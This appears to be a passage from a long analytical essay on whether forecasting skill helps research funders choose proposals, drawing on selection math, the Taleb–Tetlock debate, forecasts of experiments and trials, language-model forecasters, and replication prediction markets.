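Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and 1.28 is the cutoff that leaves 10% above it. The formula works because a project whose score is t standard deviations above average has an expected value proportional to e^(s·r·t). Weighting the bell curve of scores by this factor shifts it right by s·r without changing its shape. The area under the shifted curve above the cutoff is the share of total value in the funded tenth.

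| s | Share of value in the best 1% of projects | Gain at r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 37% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 |

Choosing at random gives a gain of 1, and no method could do better than 10. When a few projects hold much of the value, even mediocre judgment helps a lot. A correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variation in log value, but with s = 2 it makes the average grant 2.5 times as valuable as a random one. If values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of a fifth of the mean, the same correlation would add only about 11%. So if values are as unequal as s = 2 implies, a modest transfer of skill from forecasting to ranking could justify the cost of finding good forecasters.

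Accuracy is also valuable in other selection models. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) finds that when an organisation uses noisy estimates to pick the top few of many options, the true value of its choices rises as the noise falls. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) shows that when value and error are jointly normal and the share selected is fixed, the average value of the selected options is lower when assessments correlate less with value.

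The table generously assumes that all grants are the same size and that a grant makes the same proportional difference to every project. Its correlation, r, applies to the whole pool of applicants, whereas studies of funded projects cover only a restricted range of scores. The table also assumes that scores are as informative at the top as elsewhere. Reviewers like Dunn, who can weed out weak proposals but cannot tell good ones from superb ones, could have a decent overall correlation and still produce much less than the table suggests.

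The gains are also averages over many grants. Suppose two panels each make 100 grants from separate pools with s = 2, and one panel has r = 0.5 while the other has r = 0.1. The better panel should lead by 2.5 times the average value of a proposal, but the standard error is about 2.2 times that value, so even this large a difference in skill might not show up in one comparison of this size.

### Yes-or-no forecasts and real payoffs

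Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks forecasting records are close to useless for many real decisions because the forecasts answer yes-or-no questions while the decisions have open-ended payoffs. He and Tetlock wrote *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), which calls yes-or-no bets "binaries" and exposures with varying payoffs "vanilla", a term from options trading. They noted that most real exposures are vanilla, that binaries capture them poorly, and that people often answer the easier binary question without noticing they have switched questions.

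In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) gives the example of a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. The bet makes sense because a fall, though less likely, could be very large. Similarly, a venture capital investment with a very low chance of success can still be attractive if success would pay enough.

Taleb also gives a mathematical version that uses the same lognormal distribution as the selection formula. For a fixed expected value, a larger s means a more uncertain outcome. The chance that a project ends up worth more than its expected value is Φ(−s/2). As s rises from 1 to 3, that chance falls from 31% to 7%, while the share of the expected value that comes from those outcomes rises from 69% to 93%. If two projects have the same expected value, a forecaster should give the riskier one a much lower probability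 of exceeding it, although the two are equally good investments.

The size of this effect depends on the tail of the distribution. Suppose the chance that a project's value exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), known as a Pareto tail. A funder might estimate the payoff by asking forecasters for the probability that the value will exceed some high level K and multiplying it by K. The true expected payoff from outcomes above K is α/(α − 1) times this estimate. For α = 1.16, which matches the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the land, the factor is just over 7.

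This factor doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every project, but it can change the ranking when projects have different tails. Suppose a safe project has a 20% chance of exceeding K with α = 3, and a speculative one has a 5% chance with α = 1.16. Their expected payoffs from outcomes above K are 0.30K and 0.36K, so the speculative project is better even though it is a quarter as likely to exceed K. Ranking the two by perfect binary forecasts would wrongly put the safe project first.

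Taleb goes much further, concluding that calibration is "meaningless" for businesses with very skewed payoffs, and that a good record on yes-or-no forecasts may even be a sign of poor performance under some distributions. In 2022 he and two co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade".

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were not designed to assess extreme events. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and picked events that its question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues also conceded that they expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested whether their selection and training could produce teams that handle extreme risks well. This matters for research funding because the great successes a funder hopes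 for are mostly outside the 10–90% range.

They mainly argued that ranking skill is useful whatever the decision-maker's attitude to error. They estimated very roughly that a superforecaster who catches 50% of the events that happen will raise false alarms on 16% of those that don't, while an ordinary forecaster who catches as many will raise them on 31%. If both catch 84% of events, the false alarm rates are 50% and 67%. If the same skill applied to a pool in which 2% of proposals are great successes, funding the top 10% would catch about 38% of the successes using superforecasters and 21% using ordinary forecasters. That would be a large gain, but nobody had tested whether the skill applies to such rare events.

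Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, were unmoved. They wrote the expected payoff from outcomes above K as

K·P(K) + ∫ from K to ∞ of P(x) dx,

where P(x) is the probability of exceeding x. A binary forecast at K covers the K·P(K) part, but the integral can be much bigger when tails are heavy. They concluded that being good at predicting P(K) gives "no information" about the payoff. The two sides even disagreed about their shared history. Tetlock's team said that the 2013 paper had recognised the two approaches as complementary, while Taleb and colleagues understood it to say the exact opposite.

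A project's probability of success helps a funder judge its value, because among projects with similar upside, the one more likely to succeed is worth more. Taleb is right that this probability is not a payoff, but he goes too far in saying it gives "no information". The expected payoff is also an integral of yes-or-no probabilities, so a funder could ask for the chance that a project's value will exceed 10, 100 and 1,000 times the cost of the grant. Taleb objects that matching an open-ended payoff exactly would take an infinite series of bets, but a funder only needs a decent ranking, and three or four levels would capture much of the difference between a safe project and a speculative one. Checking the answers is harder, because if one project in a thousand reaches the top level, even a large funder will rarely see it happen.

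### The optimizer's curse

The proposal with the highest estimated value will usually turn out worse than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is worth an average of 0.85 less than its estimate.

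The problem grows with the number of options. If 100 proposals were equally good and reviewers' errors had a standard deviation of one point, the ten with the highest ratings would look about 1.7 points better than the average proposal. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some incorrect simulation figures from the original paper but confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

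The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, which Smith and Winkler described as "disciplined skepticism". *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives a standard version:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average,

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If true quality and reviewers' errors both have a standard deviation of 1, w is 0.5, and a proposal rated 9 in a pool that averages 5 gets an adjusted rating of 7. This is a calibration skill, because it depends on knowing how much one's own high ratings are worth.

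With heavy-tailed values, the adjustment can be very large. For example, in the selection model with s = 2 and r = 0.3, a proposal might score two standard deviations above average. A funder who took that score at face value would estimate that the project was worth 55 times as much as the typical one. After adjustment, the estimate is 3.3 times. The proposal is still an excellent choice, but a funder who relied on the unadjusted estimate might give it far too much money.

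Shrinking estimates toward the average leaves their order unchanged when they are all equally noisy. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that when some are noisier than others, shrinking can change which proposal ranks first. Suppose the average is 5 and true quality has a standard deviation of 1. A proposal in an established field is rated 7.5 with an error of 0.5, and one in a new field is rated 9 with an error of 2. The adjusted ratings are 7.0 and 5.8, so the proposal in the established field ranks first.

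That result depends on true quality varying equally in both fields. If its standard deviation in the new field is 2, the adjusted rating there is also 7.0 and the two proposals tie. Marking down a proposal just because reviewers are unsure about it would be a mistake in fields where the best projects are far better than the rest. *Valuing Winners* notes that shrinkage can mark down an option too much when it really is far better than the others, and Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, caution that such corrections are sensitive to what the analyst assumes about the spread of true values. Getting this assumption wrong would be especially harmful for a funder looking for rare breakthroughs.

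### When calibration matters and when order is enough

A funder needs only to rank proposals in the right order if it has a fixed budget, gives grants of one size and has a single panel rate every proposal on the same scale. Flores and colleagues likewise suggest evaluating predictions with ranking measures such as AUC when choices are made under a quota, and with probability scores such as Brier when each decision is made independently.

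A funder that can save its money or spend it elsewhere has to judge each proposal on its own. For example, a foundation that could save part of its budget for next year has to know whether the next proposal clears an absolute threshold. It would also need actual probabilities to decide how big the programme should be, or whether to renew a grant when no other proposals are competing for the money.

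Calibration also matters when a funder combines rankings from different panels. Suppose a physics panel gives its two best proposals 30% and 20% chances of success, when their true chances are 15% and 10%. A well-calibrated biology panel gives its two best 18% and 12%. Each panel has ranked its own field correctly, but a funder who can afford two grants of equal value will pick both physics proposals, with 0.25 expected successes. Picking the best proposal from each field would give 0.33.

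The funder could use the physics panel's track record to correct its inflated figures, but long shots succeed too rarely for this to work quickly. Two of Cole's 12 favourites succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 48% for their true success rate. That range includes 40%, so nobody could tell from this one round of grants that Cole was overconfident.

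## Predicting the results of experiments and clinical trials

The simplest way to test whether people can forecast research is to have them predict the results of experiments. Experiments usually produce a definite result within a few years, and researchers can collect forecasts beforehand. The task is also similar to a grant reviewer's, because most proposals rest on a hypothesis that might be false.

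### A hundred social science projects

The largest body of evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite people to predict its results. Recent surveys have asked about the effects of cash grants to small businesses in Iraq, and whether the price repair shops charge to fix a laptop depends on what the customer tells them. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024, which received 53,298 forecasts. According to the platform, more than 4,700 people took part. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

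Forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, but treatments with higher average forecasts generally did work better.

These overestimates lead researchers to design studies that are too small. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a team that expects an effect twice as large as the true one will recruit only a quarter of the participants it needs. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts, much as Smith and Winkler recommended for estimates of a project's value, and giving more weight to people with good records.

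Academics were somewhat more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in the field of the study made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) noted that this result on confidence differs from most earlier research and attributed it to a group of overconfident forecasters, who can be tracked across studies in the platform's data. A funder that gives more weight to the reviewers who sound most confident could therefore make worse decisions.

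The most important finding for transfer is that people who predicted one study well tended to predict others well. The correlation was substantial, and DellaVigna and Vivalt were able to identify a group of "superforecasters". The correlation would be close to zero if accuracy on research questions were mostly luck or depended on knowing about one topic.

These superforecasters earned the name by predicting social science results, though, not in a geopolitical tournament. They show that some people are consistently good at forecasting research, but not that a funder could identify them from their forecasts of wars and elections. The platform's organisers have also used "superforecasters" for a paid panel that regularly answers its surveys. A World Bank blog post describes the panel as made up of graduate students, academic researchers and faculty. Most of these people would already be plausible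 grant reviewers.

The panel did very well compared with other users. Repeat forecasters in general did not, which suggests that practice alone doesn't explain the panel's success. Its members may have been better to begin with, or they may have tried harder because they were paid and had committed to taking part. The difference matters to a funder because it can pay any reviewer to try harder but has to search for talented ones.

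### Getting the size right and getting the order right

An earlier study, *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), examines in more detail what expertise adds. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. The task had 18 versions with different incentives, such as payment per point, payment delayed by some weeks, or a comparison with other people's scores. Forecasters saw the average score in three versions and predicted the averages for the other 15.

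The forecasters were 208 academic experts in economics and psychology, 147 economics PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers. The average forecast of the academic experts correlated at 0.77 with the actual scores and was off by about 5% of the average score. Individual experts were off by about 8%, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them.

No kind of expertise improved accuracy among the academics. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and academics with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer. Having written a paper on the type of incentive in question did not help, nor did experience of running experiments with online workers. The experts had predicted that highly cited academics would be much more accurate.

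As a group, the experts predicted scores more accurately than the undergraduates, MBA students and online workers, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. In every group, the typical individual's forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the results. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts within each group, the rank correlation was 0.83 for experts and 0.95 for online workers. With only 15 treatments to rank, that difference may not mean much, but it is no evidence of an expert advantage.

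The two results are consistent because the non-experts tended to misjudge the overall level of effort. If three treatments produce average scores of 1,600, 1,900 and 2,100, and someone predicts 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, every prediction is 600 points too low but the order is correct. The correct order is enough for a funder picking the best few projects from a fixed pool.

DellaVigna and Pope also looked for ways to identify good forecasters. The best way was to check how accurately someone predicted the result of one treatment. Non-experts who were 100 points closer on that treatment tended to be about 30 points closer on the others, compared with 9 points for experts. DellaVigna and Pope combined this measure with measures of effort and confidence to predict who would be accurate, then tested those predictions on people whose data they had not used. The 20% of undergraduates and PhD students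 predicted to be most accurate had errors about 15% smaller than the experts'.

As in the Good Judgment Project, a small sample of someone's forecasts was more informative than their credentials. But the superforecasters in this experiment were better at predicting the size of effects, and the measures that identified them were much worse at predicting who would rank treatments well. A test that finds people with small errors may therefore have limited use for a funder who mainly needs a ranking.

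The experiment's results were also unusually easy for non-experts to predict. Everyone has some idea of what makes people work harder, and the descriptions of the treatments differed by about a paragraph. Online workers probably wouldn't do as well at ranking proposals for new battery chemistries.

### Choosing the better of two policies

A rank correlation is hard to interpret, so it helps to translate it into the chance of choosing correctly between two options. If forecasts and results are jointly normal with correlation r, that chance is

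1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A rank correlation of 0.4 corresponds to an r of about 0.42, which gives a 64% chance of picking the better of two treatments. The experts' average forecast, with a rank correlation of 0.83, would pick the better one about 82% of the time.

Forecasts of real policies give similar figures. *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* covers experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, with outcomes such as consumption, employment and COVID-19 vaccination. Individual experts identified the policy with the larger effect 65% of the time. The average forecast of 10 experts was right about 83% of the time, and the average of 30 was right 86% of the time. For pairs of policies whose effects clearly differed, the average of 30 was right 92% of the time.

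This suggests that a funder could gain more by asking more people than by finding better ones. In the key-pressing experiment, averaging the experts' forecasts reduced the error by more than a third, from 8% to 5%, while picking the best students reduced it by 15% relative to a typical expert. DellaVigna and Pope found an even larger advantage when they combined the two methods by averaging the forecasts of the people they had picked. But adding reviewers only cancels out errors that they don't share, so it won't help much if they all undervalue an unfamiliar approach.

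Forecasters did less well in a broader collection of studies. In *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) found 104 papers with forecasts of research results, covering more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. They tested six ways of using forecasts to choose between two policies, including the mean, the median and the share of forecasters who preferred each policy. Some beat random guessing, but Evans and colleagues described forecasters' performance on certain tasks as weak to moderate.

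In one of their examples, researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many were returned. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets with no money, 69% of those with $13 and 66% of those with $94. The actual figures were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists got the last figure right but missed the main finding, that people are more likely to return a wallet with more money in it. An average of expert forecasts is likely to be least helpful for finding studies like this, which would most interest a funder looking for surprising results.

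Evans and colleagues list grant allocation as a possible use of forecasts, but warn that both forecasters and the researchers who commission forecasts may have strategic incentives. For example, researchers might prefer the forecasts to be wrong so that they can present their results as surprising discoveries. The incentives would be stronger in a funding competition, since forecasters might have friends or rivals among the applicants.

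### Scientists against a forecast of zero

Showing that forecasts contain information is a fairly weak test. They should also be more accurate than simple rules that anyone could apply for free. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared the predictions of 640 behavioural scientists with rules such as "the treatment has no effect".

Two of the datasets came from megastudies, which test many treatments on the same population at once. One tried 53 ways to get members of a gym chain to exercise more, and the other tried 22 sets of text messages encouraging Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine. A third dataset covered 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", which test small changes such as rewording a letter.

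| | Average forecast | Average result | Scientists' squared error | Squared error of always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week | 2.5 | 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Extra vaccinations per 100 people | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.2 | 4.8 |
| Extra take-up in nudge-unit trials (percentage points) | 5.0 | 1.6 | 54.6 | 7.5 |

The forecast of zero was much more accurate in all three. The gym result is especially bad because the forecasters were practitioners at behavioural science companies, whose job is to design such treatments. They expected the average treatment to produce five extra visits every two weeks, but it produced one every six weeks. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Bowen found that they had significantly overestimated the effects of all 53 treatments.

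Without a correction for optimism, averaging more of the scientists' forecasts would not have made them more accurate than predicting zero. However many people contribute, the mean squared error of their average forecast can't be smaller than the square of its average bias. The biases were 2.3 visits, 2.4 vaccinations and 3.4 percentage points, so the minimum errors were about 5.4, 5.8 and 11.4, all larger than the errors from predicting zero.

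Experience may partly correct this optimism. In the nudge-unit data, people who had run more than five trials overestimated effects by 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 for people who had run none. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and even the most experienced group was clearly too optimistic.

Bowen also reanalysed the key-pressing experiment using a rule that drew straight lines between the three results the economists had seen. The rule assumed that people respond only to the amount they expect to earn, leaving out everything distinctive about behavioural economics. It did about as well as the economists. In one case, the economists predicted that delaying payment by two weeks would reduce the average score by 71 points, but it fell by 25.

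These comparisons measure errors in predicted effect sizes, so scientists whose errors were larger than those of the zero forecast could still have ranked the treatments usefully. Forecasting zero for every treatment cannot rank them, and neither can Ames's base-rate forecasts. Bowen's results still mean that a funder should not assume an expert's predicted effect is accurate.

Bowen suggests that the tasks may have been exceptionally hard, because scientists tend to study questions whose answers aren't obvious. Most grant proposals also address such questions. Expertise seems to help with some kinds of question. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) found that social scientists predicted social trends more accurately if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and based their predictions on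 past data. New treatments often have no comparable history to extrapolate from.

### Doctors and clinical trials

Medical researchers have not done well at predicting the results of clinical trials. In surveys by a group led by Jonathan Kimmelman at McGill University, 137 oncologists each forecast the results of five cancer trials, and 740 principal investigators forecast the results of trials they were running themselves. The investigators' forecasts of whether their trials would meet their primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to test, had a Brier score of 0.25. Always answering 50% would give the same score, and the oncologists did no better.

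Clinical trials are probably hard to predict partly because doctors are only supposed to assign patients to treatments at random when there is real doubt about which treatment is better. Obvious successes and failures are therefore less likely to reach a trial, so even a good forecaster can improve only a little on 50%.

Optimism can easily cancel that improvement. Suppose an investigator can sort trials into two equal groups, one with a 70% chance of success and the other with a 30% chance. Accurate probabilities would give a Brier score of 0.21. If the investigator is too optimistic by 20 percentage points and predicts 90% and 50%, the score rises to 0.25, the same as giving every trial a 50% chance. Yet the AUC is 0.70 in both cases, because the investigator still ranks the trials in the same order. A Brier score of 0.25 therefore doesn't prove that medical experts can't tell which trials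 are more likely to succeed.

However, a funder would have trouble getting such information from investigators' forecasts of their own trials, because each investigator rates a different project and, like the physics and biology panels, may use a different scale.

### Superforecasters against biosecurity experts

Most of these studies compare experts with simple rules or with the public. A direct test of the first transfer claim needs people who earned their forecasting record on other subjects. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a 2026 report by Parry, Williams and colleagues, comes close to such a test. It describes forecasts of a randomised trial that tested whether access to AI language models helped novices in a biology laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the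 results were known.

The trial had 153 participants. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models available in mid-2025. Forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three main tasks within eight weeks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
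| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were the furthest off. They may have underestimated how hard the tasks are for people without their training, although the report doesn't test that explanation. All three groups expected the language models to help, but the models made no significant difference in the trial.

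The superforecasters' advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. The difference between their forecasts and those of the two expert groups combined was not close to significant in standard tests (p = 0.73 for the internet-only group and 0.24 for the other). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups ranked in the same order more than 75% of the time, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

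Parry and colleagues' ranking of individuals gives somewhat stronger evidence. They scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial and found that the 15 most accurate people were 10 superforecasters, 5 biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the expected number of superforecasters in the top 15 would be about 6, and the chance of 10 or more would be about 1.6%. They acknowledge that the cutoff of 15 was arbitrary, though they tried others before settling on it.

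A bigger problem is that all 12 questions were about a single trial in which low forecasts did well. Someone who doubted both that novices could learn the tasks and that AI would help them would have scored very well without being able to tell successful experiments from unsuccessful ones. Bowen's rule that treatments have no effect would have predicted the effect of the language models more accurately than all three groups did. The superforecasters' caution helped here, but it may also have contributed to their underestimates of progress on AI benchmarks. Researchers would need to compare the same people on many trials, including some that succeeded, to find out whether superforecasters have better resolution as well as better calibration.

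### Language models as forecasters

Funders may soon have a cheaper option than recruiting superforecasters. Language models can forecast a proposal's results in minutes, and they have improved quickly. An early test used GPT-4 to predict the results of survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Correlations were similarly high for unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training, but low for field experiments.

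Newer models do well on a much wider range of studies. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments, and asked them to forecast the effects. Each model had no internet access and forecast only papers whose results appeared after its training data ended. The main sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

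The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. So the model was more accurate than the kind of simple rule that beat Bowen's behavioural scientists. The two results don't show how much better the model is than an expert, because they come from different studies and Vivalt's benchmarks did not include human forecasts of the same questions.

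The models' forecasts were also much less exaggerated. When Astra's forecast was higher by 0.10 standard deviations, the actual effect was higher by about 0.086 on average. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so a range's width gave some indication of how hard the result was to predict. Among the human forecasters on the prediction platform, by contrast, confidence was a sign of lower accuracy.

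A model may have seen results that leaked before publication. Vivalt excluded papers with earlier disclosures and asked the models to report any results they remembered. Each model still beat the average-effect benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the model had predicted best.

The results in this sample may be easier to predict than those of the proposals a funder sees, because it includes only studies with detailed plans and clear numerical results. The models tended to do better when the plans were longer. They first drew up 14,103 possible questions, most of which could not be matched to a usable result. An open-ended proposal for basic research might not produce one such question.

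In Vivalt's data, the treatments a funder would choose also depend on which forecast it uses to rank them. If a funder chose the top 10% by the models' 90th-percentile forecasts, which describe how large the effect could plausibly be, between 21% and 40% of the treatments would differ from those chosen by average forecast. A funder looking for rare large successes might prefer the 90th-percentile ranking. But a high 90th percentile can also mean that the study is small and its result will be noisy, so some of the newly chosen projects would merely have measured effects that are harder to predict.

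## Predicting which published findings will replicate

Forecasters can also predict whether a study will give the same result a second time. In a replication, researchers test a published claim on new data, following the original method as closely as they can. About half of replications in the social sciences fail, so predicting their results is a good test of whether people can tell which research will hold up.

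### How a replication market works

The organisers of a replication market choose a statistically significant claim from each paper, and a team plans how to repeat the study, usually with a larger sample. The replication normally counts as a success if it finds an effect in the same direction as the original, with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, so smaller values are stronger evidence of an effect.

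*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) analysed markets in which traders could read both the original paper and the replication plan. Traders received tokens to trade contracts that each paid one token if the claim replicated and nothing if it didn't. Trading lasted about two weeks. Once the replications were finished, the organisers exchanged the traders' tokens for money.

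With only a few dozen traders, someone who wants to buy may not find a seller, so a computer program always offers to trade. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research...*, give the pricing formula for a market of this kind. If the program has sold s more contracts than it has bought back, the price is

e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1),

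where b determines how much trading it takes to move the price. Suppose b is 50, the price starts at 50%, and a trader thinks the claim has a 70% chance. Buying about 42 contracts costs 25 tokens and raises the price to 70%. The trader makes 17 tokens if the claim replicates and loses 25 if it doesn't. Any further contract would cost more than the 0.70 tokens the trader expects it to pay.

A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ gains b × ln(p₁/p₀) if the claim replicates. This is a form of logarithmic scoring, so traders with enough tokens do best by moving the price to their own estimate of the probability.

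### The early record

The economist Robin Hanson suggested betting on scientific claims in 1995. Anna Dreber and colleagues published results from prediction markets on psychology replications in 2015. Colin Camerer and colleagues did the same for experimental economics in 2016 and for social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature* in 2018. A fourth set of markets covered Many Labs 2, a psychology project in which many laboratories repeated each study. Gordon and colleagues pooled all four sets, counting a final price of 50% or more as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

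| | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics (2016) | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Science* and *Nature* (2018) | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

The same people gave probabilities in a survey before trading, and the survey column shows how often their average was right. The difference between 73% and 66% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), although market prices were significantly closer to the outcomes on average.

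Traders were too optimistic overall, but their low prices were reliable. Only 3 of the 31 findings priced below 50% replicated, while about a third of the others failed. Some of the findings that failed may still be true, because the replication samples in the first two projects were too small to detect effects much weaker than the original ones.

A much simpler method, predicting from the original p-value alone, did just as well. In the same data, 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Someone who predicted that only the first group would replicate would have been right about 73% of the time.

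*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) develops a more precise version of this method. It uses published results to estimate how large the true effects in a field tend to be, then calculates the chance that a finding with a given p-value would replicate. Like the remedy for the optimizer's curse, this pulls impressive results towards the average.

For example, a result with a p-value of 0.05 is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If true effects vary around zero as much as sampling errors do, the best estimate of the true effect is half that, or 0.98 standard errors. A replication of the same size would then have only about a 21% chance of success. Vu and Faridani estimate the chance for such findings at 10% to 25%, depending on the field.

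They compared their forecasts with market prices for 70 findings, after adjusting for the larger samples in the replications. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets had 0.220. The markets did better on the *Science* and *Nature* papers, worse in economics and equally well in psychology. So a formula using only published statistics matched the combined judgment of dozens of researchers, who may have been relying mostly on the same statistics.

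*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat weaker results from another set of markets, which covered classic studies in psychology and decision-making. Prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. Traders expected 70% of the studies to replicate, and 57% did.

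### Markets and discussion groups in SCORE

The largest project of this kind is Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), which the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2019. Its researchers sampled claims from 3,900 social science papers published between 2009 and 2018, and released their main results in April 2026.

Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. By the usual criterion, 49% of the papers replicated, but 13 ways of judging success gave rates from 29% to 75%. The typical effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, most of which were very likely to detect an effect of the original size.

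Two teams collected human forecasts. One, Replication Markets, was open to the public. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), an announcement on a statistics blog, said the team expected about 500 forecasters and would pay over $100,000 to the most accurate. Participants answered surveys about the claims, then traded on them with play money.

The other team, repliCATS, used structured discussion, which *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) describes. Each member of a group reads the paper, privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance that the claim will replicate, and has to explain them. The members then see one another's answers and discuss them. Finally, each member privately makes new estimates, which the team combines using a formula. Traders, by contrast, can profit from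 a disagreement without explaining it.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared both teams' forecasts with the results of 37 high-powered replications. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76, meaning that about three-quarters of the time, a claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that did not. Median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS, a difference of only two claims.

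Other reports of SCORE give higher figures because there are many ways to combine individual forecasts. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset alone includes 38. Depending on the method, accuracy ranged from 68% to 76% for Replication Markets and from 59% to 78% for repliCATS. A press release from the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated the replications, gives only the best figures, 76% and 78%, and seems to have swapped the two teams (*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). The medians are a fairer guide, because picking the best of many methods after seeing the results exaggerates how well that method would work next time. The New York Times (2026) reported that experts were right about three-quarters of the time, but that figure is for a larger set of 132 replications.

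An AUC of 0.76 would be useful for choosing among claims. If the forecasts for claims that replicate and claims that fail follow bell curves of equal width, the centres of the curves are one standard deviation apart at this AUC. If half of all claims replicate, about 87% of the top-rated tenth would then replicate.

### Machine forecasts

SCORE also funded three automated systems, which used methods such as markets with bot traders and models based on features of each paper. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) designed them to predict human experts' judgments of each claim (*Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*). The systems reproduced the general spread of those judgments to a modest degree but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

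A bot market in a related experiment had a similar problem (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*). Its final prices ranged from roughly 62% to 76%, according to a summary on the review site PREreview, so it predicted that all 30 test claims would replicate. Some of the earlier optimism about machine forecasts also had a weak basis. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023) found that one well-known model's training data included duplicate papers and that its predictions were correlated with irrelevant features such as writing style.

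In 2025, the Center for Open Science launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge, which was open to outside teams using language models or any other automated method. According to the Center's report on the first round, teams received the text of each claim and, where available, its effect size and p-value, plus hundreds of earlier replication results for training. The benchmark was a Brier score of 0.25, which a team would get by always answering 50%.

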